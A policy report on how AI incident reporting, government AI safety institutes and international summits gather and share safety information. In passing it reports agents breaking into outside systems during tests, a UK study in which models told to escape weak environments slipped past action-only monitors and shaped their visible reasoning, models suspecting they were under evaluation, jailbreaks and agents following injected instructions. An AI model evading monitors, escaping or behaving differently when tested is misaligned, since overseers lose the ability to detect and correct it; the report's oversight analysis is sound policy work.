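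In August, OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A company that has already had to disclose its failures has a commercial reason to want its rivals to do the same, but that doesn't make the request a bad one.

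## How should an incident-reporting system be designed?

The best-supported design has two channels, one mandatory and one voluntary. Developers would have to report serious incidents and clearly defined near misses, beginning with a short notice. Anyone could report smaller problems to a body with no power to punish them. Independent investigators would examine the worst cases. Each of these parts has worked in other industries, but nobody has tried them together on AI developers. Officials would also need enough staff to read the reports.

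### Learning or accountability

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares nine US industries, including aviation, rail, healthcare and nuclear power. Most reporting systems either help an industry learn from its mistakes or hold companies responsible for them, and few attempt both. A pilot who expects a fine for admitting an error may not report it, but if a regulator promised never to act on a report, a careless company could report its failures and continue as before. Wei and Heim suggest that governments that want both learning and accountability may need separate systems.

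The best-known learning system, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), grew out of a near miss. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake in the same place and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board.

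NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, with funding from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Reporting is voluntary and confidential. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days and select some for full analysis. Staff remove identifying details and eventually destroy the original reports. If someone reports an inadvertent violation within 10 days, the FAA waives any fine or licence suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or accident or the person has a recent record of violations.

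ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That is about one alert for every 280 reports. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots could misread in bad weather. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

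NASA also runs a railway version, which has done much worse. Only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies took part, and some withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Putting a neutral body in charge is therefore not enough to make companies report.

### Does the comparison with aviation hold?

The TWA story is a good analogy for AI in one respect, because an early warning from one developer in 2026 could have prompted the others to check their own test environments.

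The incentives are less similar. Most ASRS reports come from individuals, many of whom have a licence to protect, so a promise not to suspend it is valuable. In AI, many of the most useful reports would come from companies, which have to think about rivals, lawsuits and investors. Removing names also protects a pilot better than it would protect a frontier developer, because there are so few developers that readers could often guess which one was involved.

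Wei and Heim add that labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, while the AI industry has almost no unions. General-purpose models can also cause harm in many industries, which makes it harder to decide who should report to whom. The FAA's close relationship with airlines has helped reporting, but a similar relationship in AI could give companies too much influence over their regulator.

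ASRS also works alongside strict regulation. The FAA licenses pilots and certifies aircraft, and airlines must report certain accidents. The FAA can forgive honest mistakes because it has other ways to deal with dangerous operators. The US government has no comparable powers over AI developers, so copying only the voluntary part would leave out much of what makes aviation safe. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues for a legally mandated system instead. It groups frontier AI with aviation, civil nuclear power and sensitive life-science research as sectors that pose extreme risks to national security.

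### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's September 2026 brief, by Zaheed Kara, proposes seven changes to the US state and EU regimes.

| Recommendation | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Make developers report near misses | Most current duties start only after harm |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Many of the 2026 break-ins happened during tests, and lawyers dispute whether EU law covers unreleased models |
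| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Companies investigate themselves |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it | Hugging Face did not know whose agent had attacked it |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Nobody can reconstruct an incident without the logs |
| Pilot safe harbours, which reduce liability for those who report in good faith | Fear of legal action discourages early, candid reports |
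| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | A company can report an incident without other developers learning how to avoid it |

The recommendation on near misses would probably produce the most new information, but it is also the most likely to overwhelm the office that receives the reports.

### What should trigger a report?

The simplest trigger for a required report is harm, because a death or a large financial loss is usually easy to recognise. A law that waits for such harm also produces few reports. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that governments would hear about mass harm anyway. They also criticise triggers such as "deception", because a company may have to investigate an incident before it can tell whether the law covers it, even though the report is supposed to start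 the investigation.

Near misses provide much more evidence than harmful events. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 per cent caused major harm. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for each harmful event, though nobody knows the ratio for AI.

To see what a near-miss system could add, suppose a fault in how companies isolate their tests causes 20 near misses for each harmful incident, and companies report a quarter of the near misses.

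| Before the first harm | Harm-only system | Near-miss system |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses that have happened, on average | 20 | 20 |
| Reports the office has, on average | 0 | 5 |
| Chance that it has at least one report | 0% | 83% |
| Chance that it has at least two | 0% | 69% |

The percentages assume that events happen in random order. For each harmful incident there are five reported near misses, so the harm comes first one time in six. If companies reported only one near miss in 20, the office would receive an average of one report per harmful incident, and the harm would come first half the time. The averages also assume that all companies are equally willing to report. If the company with the fault never reports, the office learns nothing from it, even if other companies report honestly.

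The main argument against a near-miss trigger is that near misses are hard to define, and companies can exploit a vague definition. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers told US regulators that defects were not related to safety, though one later recalled cars for the same problems. Exemptions can also create loopholes. When some states exempted encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, companies did not report thefts in which the attacker had also taken the encryption key. The Frontier Model Forum also advises defining incident reporting precisely.

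Near misses are easy to leave out of an incident definition, as NIST's early thinking shows. In *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), slides from NIST's May workshop, an attack on an AI system counts as an incident if it "actually or imminently" jeopardises the system's security, but a malfunction counts only if it causes harm. An attack that almost succeeded in stealing a model could therefore count as an incident, but an agent's escape would not if it did no damage. The October guidance on control incidents avoids this gap.

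A law could make near misses easier to recognise by listing observable events, such as an agent entering an outside system without permission or disabling its own monitoring. Staff would not have to decide what the agent intended or how much the event raised the risk of catastrophe.

Governments could also require a report when a developer discovers a dangerous capability. Arnold and Llerena favour reporting unexpected information about advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. These reports could give defenders time to prepare before anything goes wrong. But a capability often improves gradually, so it may be unclear when a reporting deadline should start. It seems better to put most of this information in regular reports on each model and use incident reports for surprises.

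### Who should report?

Developers are the obvious first source of incident reports, because they hold the logs and know their models. Compulsory reporting by manufacturers can also supply most of the reports a regulator receives. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that medical device makers file 90 per cent of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's central database.

Developers miss things, as the Hugging Face case showed. Other industries collect reports from several groups for this reason. The FAA has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different kinds of aviation workers. In its data on collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of all reports and added details to another 7 per cent.

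Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain. That includes deployers, the organisations that put a model to use, and open models, whose developers often cannot see incidents. A threshold based on training compute can miss a modest model that runs as an agent with broad access to other systems, so they would look at an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it operates. They note that developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments.

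The objections to this are mostly practical. A small company may not be able to tell whether the model, its own software or a user's instructions caused a failure. Several companies might report the same event, and criminals who use open models won't report themselves.

CIRCIA is the federal law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Its proposed rule exempts most small businesses but still covers those in some sectors, and anyone outside the rule can report voluntarily. An AI law could strike a similar compromise by requiring reports from deployers that run highly autonomous agents in places such as hospitals and power grids, and giving everyone else a simple voluntary form.

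### How fast, and to whom?

A short deadline gets a warning out while it is still useful, but it can take staff away from stopping the incident. The amount of detail required matters as much as the deadline. *CIRCIA* (Jaikaran, 2024), a Congressional Research Service brief, lists what the proposed rule would require in the first report, including a timeline, the vulnerabilities exploited, the defences in place and samples of any malware. That is a lot to assemble in 72 hours, and the state AI laws require much less.

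Wei and Heim think phased reporting, starting with a quick first notice, may suit severe AI incidents. Arnold and Llerena would allow more time to report many other incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, and would collect some information through periodic reports.

A company can reasonably take more time to report to the government, but not to warn the victim, as the Medicare case showed. A law could therefore set separate deadlines, requiring companies to warn an affected organisation as soon as they identify it, notify the authorities of serious incidents within about 72 hours, and report minor near misses in monthly batches.

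The choice of who receives reports also involves a trade-off. A regulator can demand missing information and order changes, but companies may fear what it will do with their reports. Wei and Heim note that regulators may also avoid asking for reports that could make the regulators themselves look bad. Companies may have more trust in a body without enforcement powers, but that body has to rely on their cooperation. In the United States, CAISI, the AI safety institute at NIST, could plausibly receive voluntary reports because it tests models and does not regulate developers, but mandatory reporting needs an office that can enforce it.

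Companies can file a single report even when several offices need the information. The Coast Guard's National Response Center, for example, takes one report of an oil spill or a rail accident and passes it to the right agencies. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) draw on other sectors' systems to propose a hybrid, which Wei and Heim describe as one reporting standard for government, industry and non-profits. Either approach would help companies avoid sending slightly different accounts to several authorities. This problem already exists in cybersecurity, which has more than 50 federal reporting requirements in addition to state ones.

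Information also has to reach someone who can use it. Arnold and Llerena worry that reports relevant to national security will stay in state offices that lack the expertise to act on them. They point out that Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets European authorities share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, which could give US agencies access to reports that no US law requires.

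### How much should the public see?

Publication lets people outside the company and the government find mistakes in the official account. After OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, researchers and engineers publicly asked how secure the test environment had been and what instructions the agents had received. Arnold and Llerena regard such outside scrutiny as a major benefit of disclosure.

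Publishing reports immediately and in full could also help attackers and expose trade secrets, and it would probably make companies more cautious in what they write. CIRCIA exempts reports from public-records requests for similar reasons.

ASRS keeps reporters' identities confidential but puts selected reports, without names, in a public database. This would protect frontier developers less, because people would often guess which company was involved. A better arrangement for AI would be a confidential full report, followed by a public account once the affected organisations have fixed the problem. The public account could therefore name the company, but leave out technical details that are still dangerous. A fixed publication date would stop the company from delaying the account indefinitely.

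### Who should investigate?

A company investigating its own incident can begin immediately, understands its own systems and doesn't have to give outsiders access to a dangerous model. For a minor near miss, an internal investigation is probably enough. But after a serious incident, the company has a reason to blame a narrow technical fault when the real cause may be a management decision.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is one model for an independent investigator. It investigates accidents but does not regulate the companies involved, and it lets them and outside experts take part. Companies cooperate partly because taking part gives them access to information about the accident. Wei and Heim credit this arrangement, along with the board's insulation from politics, for making its investigations more collaborative. The NTSB's investigation of the TWA crash uncovered the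 earlier United near miss.

An independent board for AI would set its own scope, which METR and Redwood Research could not do in the Hugging Face case. It could also compare incidents across companies, which no developer can do alone.

An AI board would face two problems that the NTSB mostly avoids. First, a plane crash is hard to hide, but an AI agent's escape may be visible only in a company's logs, so investigators would depend on the reporting system to find cases. Second, many of the people with the right expertise work for the companies under investigation. The board could let them take part, as the NTSB does, but would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

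Investigators would need to see more than the agent's final actions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) traces incidents through a chain of causes that includes training and design choices as well as external conditions. Arnold and Llerena would also ask which safeguards the company had switched off and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. Much of this evidence could disappear if the company deleted its logs. CIRCIA's proposed rule would make organisations keep incident records for at least two years, which is a useful precedent for GovAI's recommendation on data. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, so investigators shouldn't rely on the model's own explanation.

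### What should follow a report?

Neither ASRS nor the NTSB can order anyone to fix a problem. They send alerts or recommendations to organisations that can. This keeps companies cooperative, but it only works if someone else can require a fix. The state offices that receive AI incident reports can't require a developer to change its safeguards, so the compulsory plans and follow-up checks that GovAI recommends would fill a gap.

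Penalties can also help. Wei and Heim cite a study that found 10.1 per cent fewer identity-theft complaints, on average, where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. This may be because companies became more careful. But if reporting an incident reliably led to a fine, companies would have a reason not to look for incidents.

The proposed CIRCIA rule would penalise companies more for failing to report an incident than for the incident itself. Regulators could not use a company's report as the basis for action against that company, though they could use the same information if they obtained it elsewhere. If a company failed to report, CISA could issue a subpoena and, if that failed, refer the case to the Justice Department. An AI law could work the same way and also penalise companies that don't carry out agreed repairs.

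### The cost of reading the reports

CISA expected its rule to cover up to 316,244 organisations and produce 210,525 reports over 11 years, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It estimated that the rule would cost industry $1.4 billion and the federal government $1.2 billion. The federal cost is about $5,700 per report. At that rate, an AI office that received 1,000 reports a year would cost roughly $6 million annually. This estimate is crude because much of the spending comes before the first report. CISA requested $116 million for the programme in 2025 alone, according to SecurityWeek.

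Critics in JD Supra's *Navigating Profound Change* fear that reports of minor disruptions will overwhelm CISA. Jaikaran explains that the agency set a fairly low reporting threshold to help it find significant attacks and patterns among them. Both points are reasonable, because finding patterns requires many reports and enough time to analyse them.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 8,846 reports in February 2026 and issued 36 alerts. Its analysts handle this volume by combining reports about the same event and fully analysing only some of the rest. But ASRS began with about 400 reports a month and had decades to grow, while a new AI office with few staff could receive thousands in its first year. Starting with a short list of reportable near misses and extending it as the staff grows would be safer.

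The cost may also explain why experts rank this work higher for importance than for cost-effectiveness. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank ways of improving AI security. Sharing information and incidents came second for importance but sixth for cost-effectiveness.

Delay is another drawback. Congress passed CIRCIA in March 2022 and left CISA to define who must report and what. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 but missed the legal deadline of October 2025. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reports that it then missed a target of May 2026. The rule did not reach the White House until 1 October 2026. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, according to Mascellino.

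SC Media reports that a government shutdown caused some of the delay. CISA also had to deal with many requests for a narrower scope and closer alignment with other federal rules. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, says officials have worked hard on that alignment (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

California took the opposite approach and wrote its definitions into the statute. SB 53 took effect three months after the governor signed it, but its definition was too narrow for the incidents that followed. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have limited power to adjust what companies must report. Legislators could combine the two approaches by putting a workable list of reportable events in the law, with a fixed start date, and letting an agency revise the list.

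## How do government AI safety institutes obtain and share information?

AI safety institutes learn about frontier models mainly by testing them, under agreements with the companies that build them. They share their findings privately with the developer, brief officials, and publish some of the results. Testing gives governments their own evidence, whereas the reporting laws mostly give them a company's summary of its own work. But neither the UK nor the US institute can make a company hand over a model, and in autumn 2026 the UK institute lost early access to new American models for more than two weeks.

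### From agreement to publication

An institute usually starts by signing a memorandum of understanding with a developer. The memorandum sets out what each side intends to do, such as sharing models before release, but it isn't normally legally binding.

The kind of access matters as much as the timing. Testers can find out whether the safeguards work by using the same version as customers. But they need a version with the safeguards reduced or removed to learn what the model could do for someone who got past them. They may also need to read the model's full reasoning, which companies often hide from customers.

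Staff then give the model tasks in the areas that most concern the government, such as finding and exploiting flaws in practice software. Red-teamers also try to get round its safeguards. The developer needs the results quickly so that it can fix problems before release. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, companies use the UK institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards, and the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies work closely with the institute on threats.

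Ministers mostly need conclusions rather than test data. On 29 November 2026 the UK institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who quoted the letter to MPs the next day (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The government published the letter that afternoon (AI Security Institute, 2026). The institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it called this highly uncertain. It also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham then proposed four principles, including rapid incident reporting and independent checks on developers, so the institute's advice reached both the public and policy within two days.

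Most findings don't become public this quickly, and some never do, for the same security and commercial reasons that limit what companies disclose.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute grew out of a government task force and opened as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee by letter that the new name reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute has continued to study loss of control under its new name.

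The AI Security Institute describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. In 2025 it reported funding of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), the institute has recruited well despite paying less than the private sector.

The institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Another minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities.

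No statute gives the UK's AI Security Institute its role or powers, so ministers can change its remit much as they changed its name. Its website still describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government has since abolished. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, an earlier plan would have turned the AI Security Institute into an arm's-length body and made companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding, but Parliament has not passed such a law.

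The AI Security Institute's closeness to ministers has advantages. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Someone who understood the institute's tests could therefore explain them directly to the prime minister. But it's harder for an institute to criticise government policy when one of its leaders helps make that policy.

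Parliament has had more trouble getting a meeting with the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter of September 2026, Byrne (2026) complained that his committee had asked in July to meet the institute and waited almost two months for a response. The institute then offered a date during a recess, when members were unavailable.

### The US institute, CAISI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it within NIST. Congress gave it up to $10 million in 2024, much less than its British counterpart received. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 its abbreviation had become CAISSI. It is now the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI, and it emphasizes national security and competition with other countries. It has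 no power to license or fine developers.

The US institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. The institute also planned to work with its UK counterpart to give the companies feedback on safety. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

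Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, a month after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the main terms:

- CAISI can evaluate models before release, test them again afterwards and carry out other research.
- The agreements support testing in classified environments.
- Staff from across government may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists in AI and national security.

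NIST adds that developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets CAISI test what the models can do as well as how well the company has protected them. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. (That figure counts evaluations, so it can't be compared directly with the UK's 30 models.)

The announcement leaves out terms that would show how much the agreements are worth: whether a company must submit every major model, how much time testers get, who can veto publication, and what happens if a company withdraws. Meta was not part of either announcement.

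CAISI also has less staff and computing power than the companies it tests. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, says in Gold's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* that this limits how rigorously CAISI can test models, though the new partnerships could help. Executive Order 14409, signed a month later, set up a separate voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities.

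### What published evaluations have found

In December 2025 the UK institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. For the report's comparison of safeguards, the institute's red-teamers measured how long they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

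The increase is good evidence that companies can make attacks much harder. But the testers still found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied across companies. A few hours of expert work would not deter a well-funded attacker, especially if the resulting jailbreak could be shared.

A later study by the AI Security Institute compared the cyber abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026, near the top of the institute's newer range.

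This finding gives officials a rough deadline for installing defences. If a closed model becomes able to attack a type of industrial equipment in January, they might expect a downloadable model to match it between May and August, so defences that take a year to install would come too late.

CAISI's best-known early evaluation, from September 2025, also covered open-weight models. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were, on average, 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

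The testers didn't need a developer's permission for either open-weight study, because they could download the models themselves. Institutes are therefore freer to publish bad results about these models than about a partner's unreleased model, so the published evaluations may not be a fair sample of what the institutes know.

### Harder to monitor

The UK institute's December 2026 findings depended much more on access from companies. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a monitor can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. The monitor is often another AI model, which reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action before it causes harm.

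In May the institute predicted that this kind of oversight would become harder. During its pre-release tests of frontier models, it then tracked the properties that make monitoring possible. Taylor and colleagues found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

An accompanying article, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, gives the main reasons. Newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor has less to read. They are also better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In one set of tests, the institute told models to escape from deliberately weak simulated environments. Recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

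These tests show that a company can't assume a monitor that worked on one model will work on the next. They aren't evidence that models routinely hide misconduct in ordinary use, because the testers asked for some of the behaviour and deliberately made the environments weak. The institute concluded that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

In 96 per cent of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere, which makes a good result less reassuring for the institute. Tests can also go wrong in more direct ways. Taylor and colleagues mention that one recent incident of unintended AI behaviour happened during the institute's own testing.

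### The EU AI Office and other institutes

The EU AI Office is a regulator, so it doesn't have to rely on a company's consent.

| | UK institute | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | November 2023 | Announced November 2023 | 2024 |
| How it gets access to a model | Developer agrees | Developer agrees | Can require it since August 2026 |
| Penalty for refusing | None | None | Fine |
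| Main use of findings | Advice to government, better safeguards | National security advice, better safeguards | Enforcing the EU AI Act |

The AI Office has legal powers to examine models that the UK institute lacks, but it has fewer people who can test them. When enforcement began, its model-evaluation unit was about a third the size of the technical staff that the UK institute had reported a year earlier. The right to examine a model is much less useful to a regulator without the staff to do it.

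Other governments have set up smaller bodies, mostly for research, testing methods and standards. Japan's institute opened in February 2024 at a public technology agency. It has published a guide to AI incident response, which Raunak and Cihon listed among the existing resources for American guidance. Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 at a state research institute, but the science ministry holds the power to investigate companies. India announced an institute in January 2025 that works through a network of universities and other partners. Canada launched its own in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It has the same abbreviation as the American body, CAISI.

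The institutes share methods more readily than findings about particular models. Several of them use Inspect, the UK institute's free software for running evaluations, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The UK institute also agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with Australia's, according to the AI Security Institute blog. (An international network links many of these bodies too.)

A country can open an institute without being able to do much testing. Qiao and colleagues found that most of the 24 countries they assessed were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and verification. Institutes also don't automatically hear about incidents, as Australia's late notice of the Medicare breach showed.

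### When the White House asked companies to wait

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until US agencies had reviewed them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes another reason: "Because they're American companies".

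The administration then reversed its decision, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, but that is also the time between the two newspaper reports, so the real interruption may have been longer. Anthropic had already declined to submit another model within the previous month, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

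The security concern was reasonable, since a model that finds flaws in American systems is sensitive. But the UK institute had tested such models before, and if countries review a model one after another, it could have little time for testing before release. The episode showed that the institute's access depends on the US government as well as on the companies, since an informal request was enough to put years of cooperation at risk.

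### Does voluntary access make companies candid?

Supporters of the voluntary approach argue that companies are more open with testers who can't punish them. A developer that expects a fine may hand over only what the law lists and have lawyers check every answer, while one that expects free expert help has a reason to show its weaknesses. The best evidence is that companies have already shared unreleased models, versions without safeguards and non-public classifiers, none of which reporting laws in the US states require.

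Yet this evidence comes from companies that chose to cooperate. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that a committee of MPs found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-release testing, despite promises made at the 2023 summit. A company with something serious to hide can decline to cooperate. Nobody has shown that the cooperating companies would share less with testers who had a legal right to access but no power to fine.

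In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly objects that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and the company disagree about safety. The committee lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework. Having no guarantee of action in a disagreement may be the most serious weakness, because an institute that found a dangerous flaw the day before a launch could only advise the company to delay.

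Safety institutes sometimes have little time to test a model. In December 2024, the UK and US institutes reported that they had tested OpenAI's o1 model in a limited time and with finite resources. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut some testers' time from months to days. A short test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one in a few days is weak evidence that the model doesn't have it.

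Confidentiality helps companies share sensitive material, but it also keeps outsiders from judging the tests. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's report on the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. An institute could reduce this problem without exposing secrets by publishing how many days it had to test each model, what access it received and whether the company refused any request.

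Political control is harder to fix. In its DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI also measured how often models repeated Chinese government narratives, a topic the administration had assigned to it in the AI Action Plan. Officials can reasonably want to know this, but when a politician can choose the institute's questions and rename it, an important risk may go untested because it has fallen out of favour.

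In American aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports while the FAA enforces the rules. A government might preserve candour in a similar way by leaving testing to an institute with no power to fine, and giving a separate regulator the power to guarantee access. Britain would still have a jurisdiction problem, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but it would do little to help the institute test a model that a company used only in its home country.

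## What do international summits and networks add?

International summits have done more to set deadlines than to share information. They pushed companies to publish safety frameworks, gave several governments an occasion to set up testing institutes, and started a scientific report on AI risks. But very little confidential information about particular models or incidents passes through the bodies they created. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, though neither country has published how it will work.

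### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The UK hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the EU that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and that countries should study the risks together. A smaller group of governments and companies, without China, also agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. The agreement did not oblige any company to submit a model. The UK and the United States announced their safety institutes around the same time, and the summit's participants commissioned a scientific report from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

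South Korea and the UK held the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and four more joined later. The leaders of ten countries and the EU backed cooperation between safety institutes, which led to an international network that November. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to work on thresholds for severe risks. China, which had signed at Bletchley, was not among them.

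About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit in February 2025. The United States and the UK, which had set up the first safety institutes, refused. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in a speech at the summit. The British government refused for nearly the opposite reason, saying that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

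The United States and China both endorsed the declaration from the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) lists 86 countries and two international organisations as endorsers, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91, probably because more joined after the summit closed. The declaration contains no concrete commitments, which helps explain why so many governments could sign it.

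AI companies made two voluntary promises in New Delhi, according to IAPP's *Notes from Asia Pacific region*. They would share anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs and productivity, and they would improve testing in different languages and cultural settings. Both promises could be useful, but a government would not learn from either that a model had become dangerous or that an agent had escaped.

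The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will lead the preparations, and the Swiss government plans to spend nearly 6 million francs, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Switzerland wants to involve developing countries and to connect rule-making more closely with science and practical use, as La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports. That agenda could include incident reporting, but the Swiss government has not promised it.

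### Did companies keep the Seoul commitments?

Each company that signed in Seoul promised to assess severe risks, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and explain what it would do if a model reached one of them. It promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. It also promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, about nine months later. Where details were too sensitive to publish, it was supposed to share them with trusted bodies such as its home government.

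CSIS counts these commitments among the lightest of the nine frameworks it compares, and suggests that negotiation with the companies in the weeks before the summit shaped the text. Companies set their own thresholds. The commitments include no penalties or whistleblower protections, and nobody is responsible for checking compliance.

Publication is the easiest promise to check. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR had found published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, and the other nine companies did so afterwards. None of the Chinese signatories was on METR's list. xAI published only a draft by the deadline. It promised a final version within three months but took about six. Some of the companies without a framework may not have been training frontier models, so this count may understate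 compliance among the companies that mattered most.

The frameworks vary in quality. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. These results suggest that a company could keep its Seoul promise to publish a framework with a fairly weak document. They don't measure compliance, because nobody in Seoul promised to meet SaferAI's criteria.

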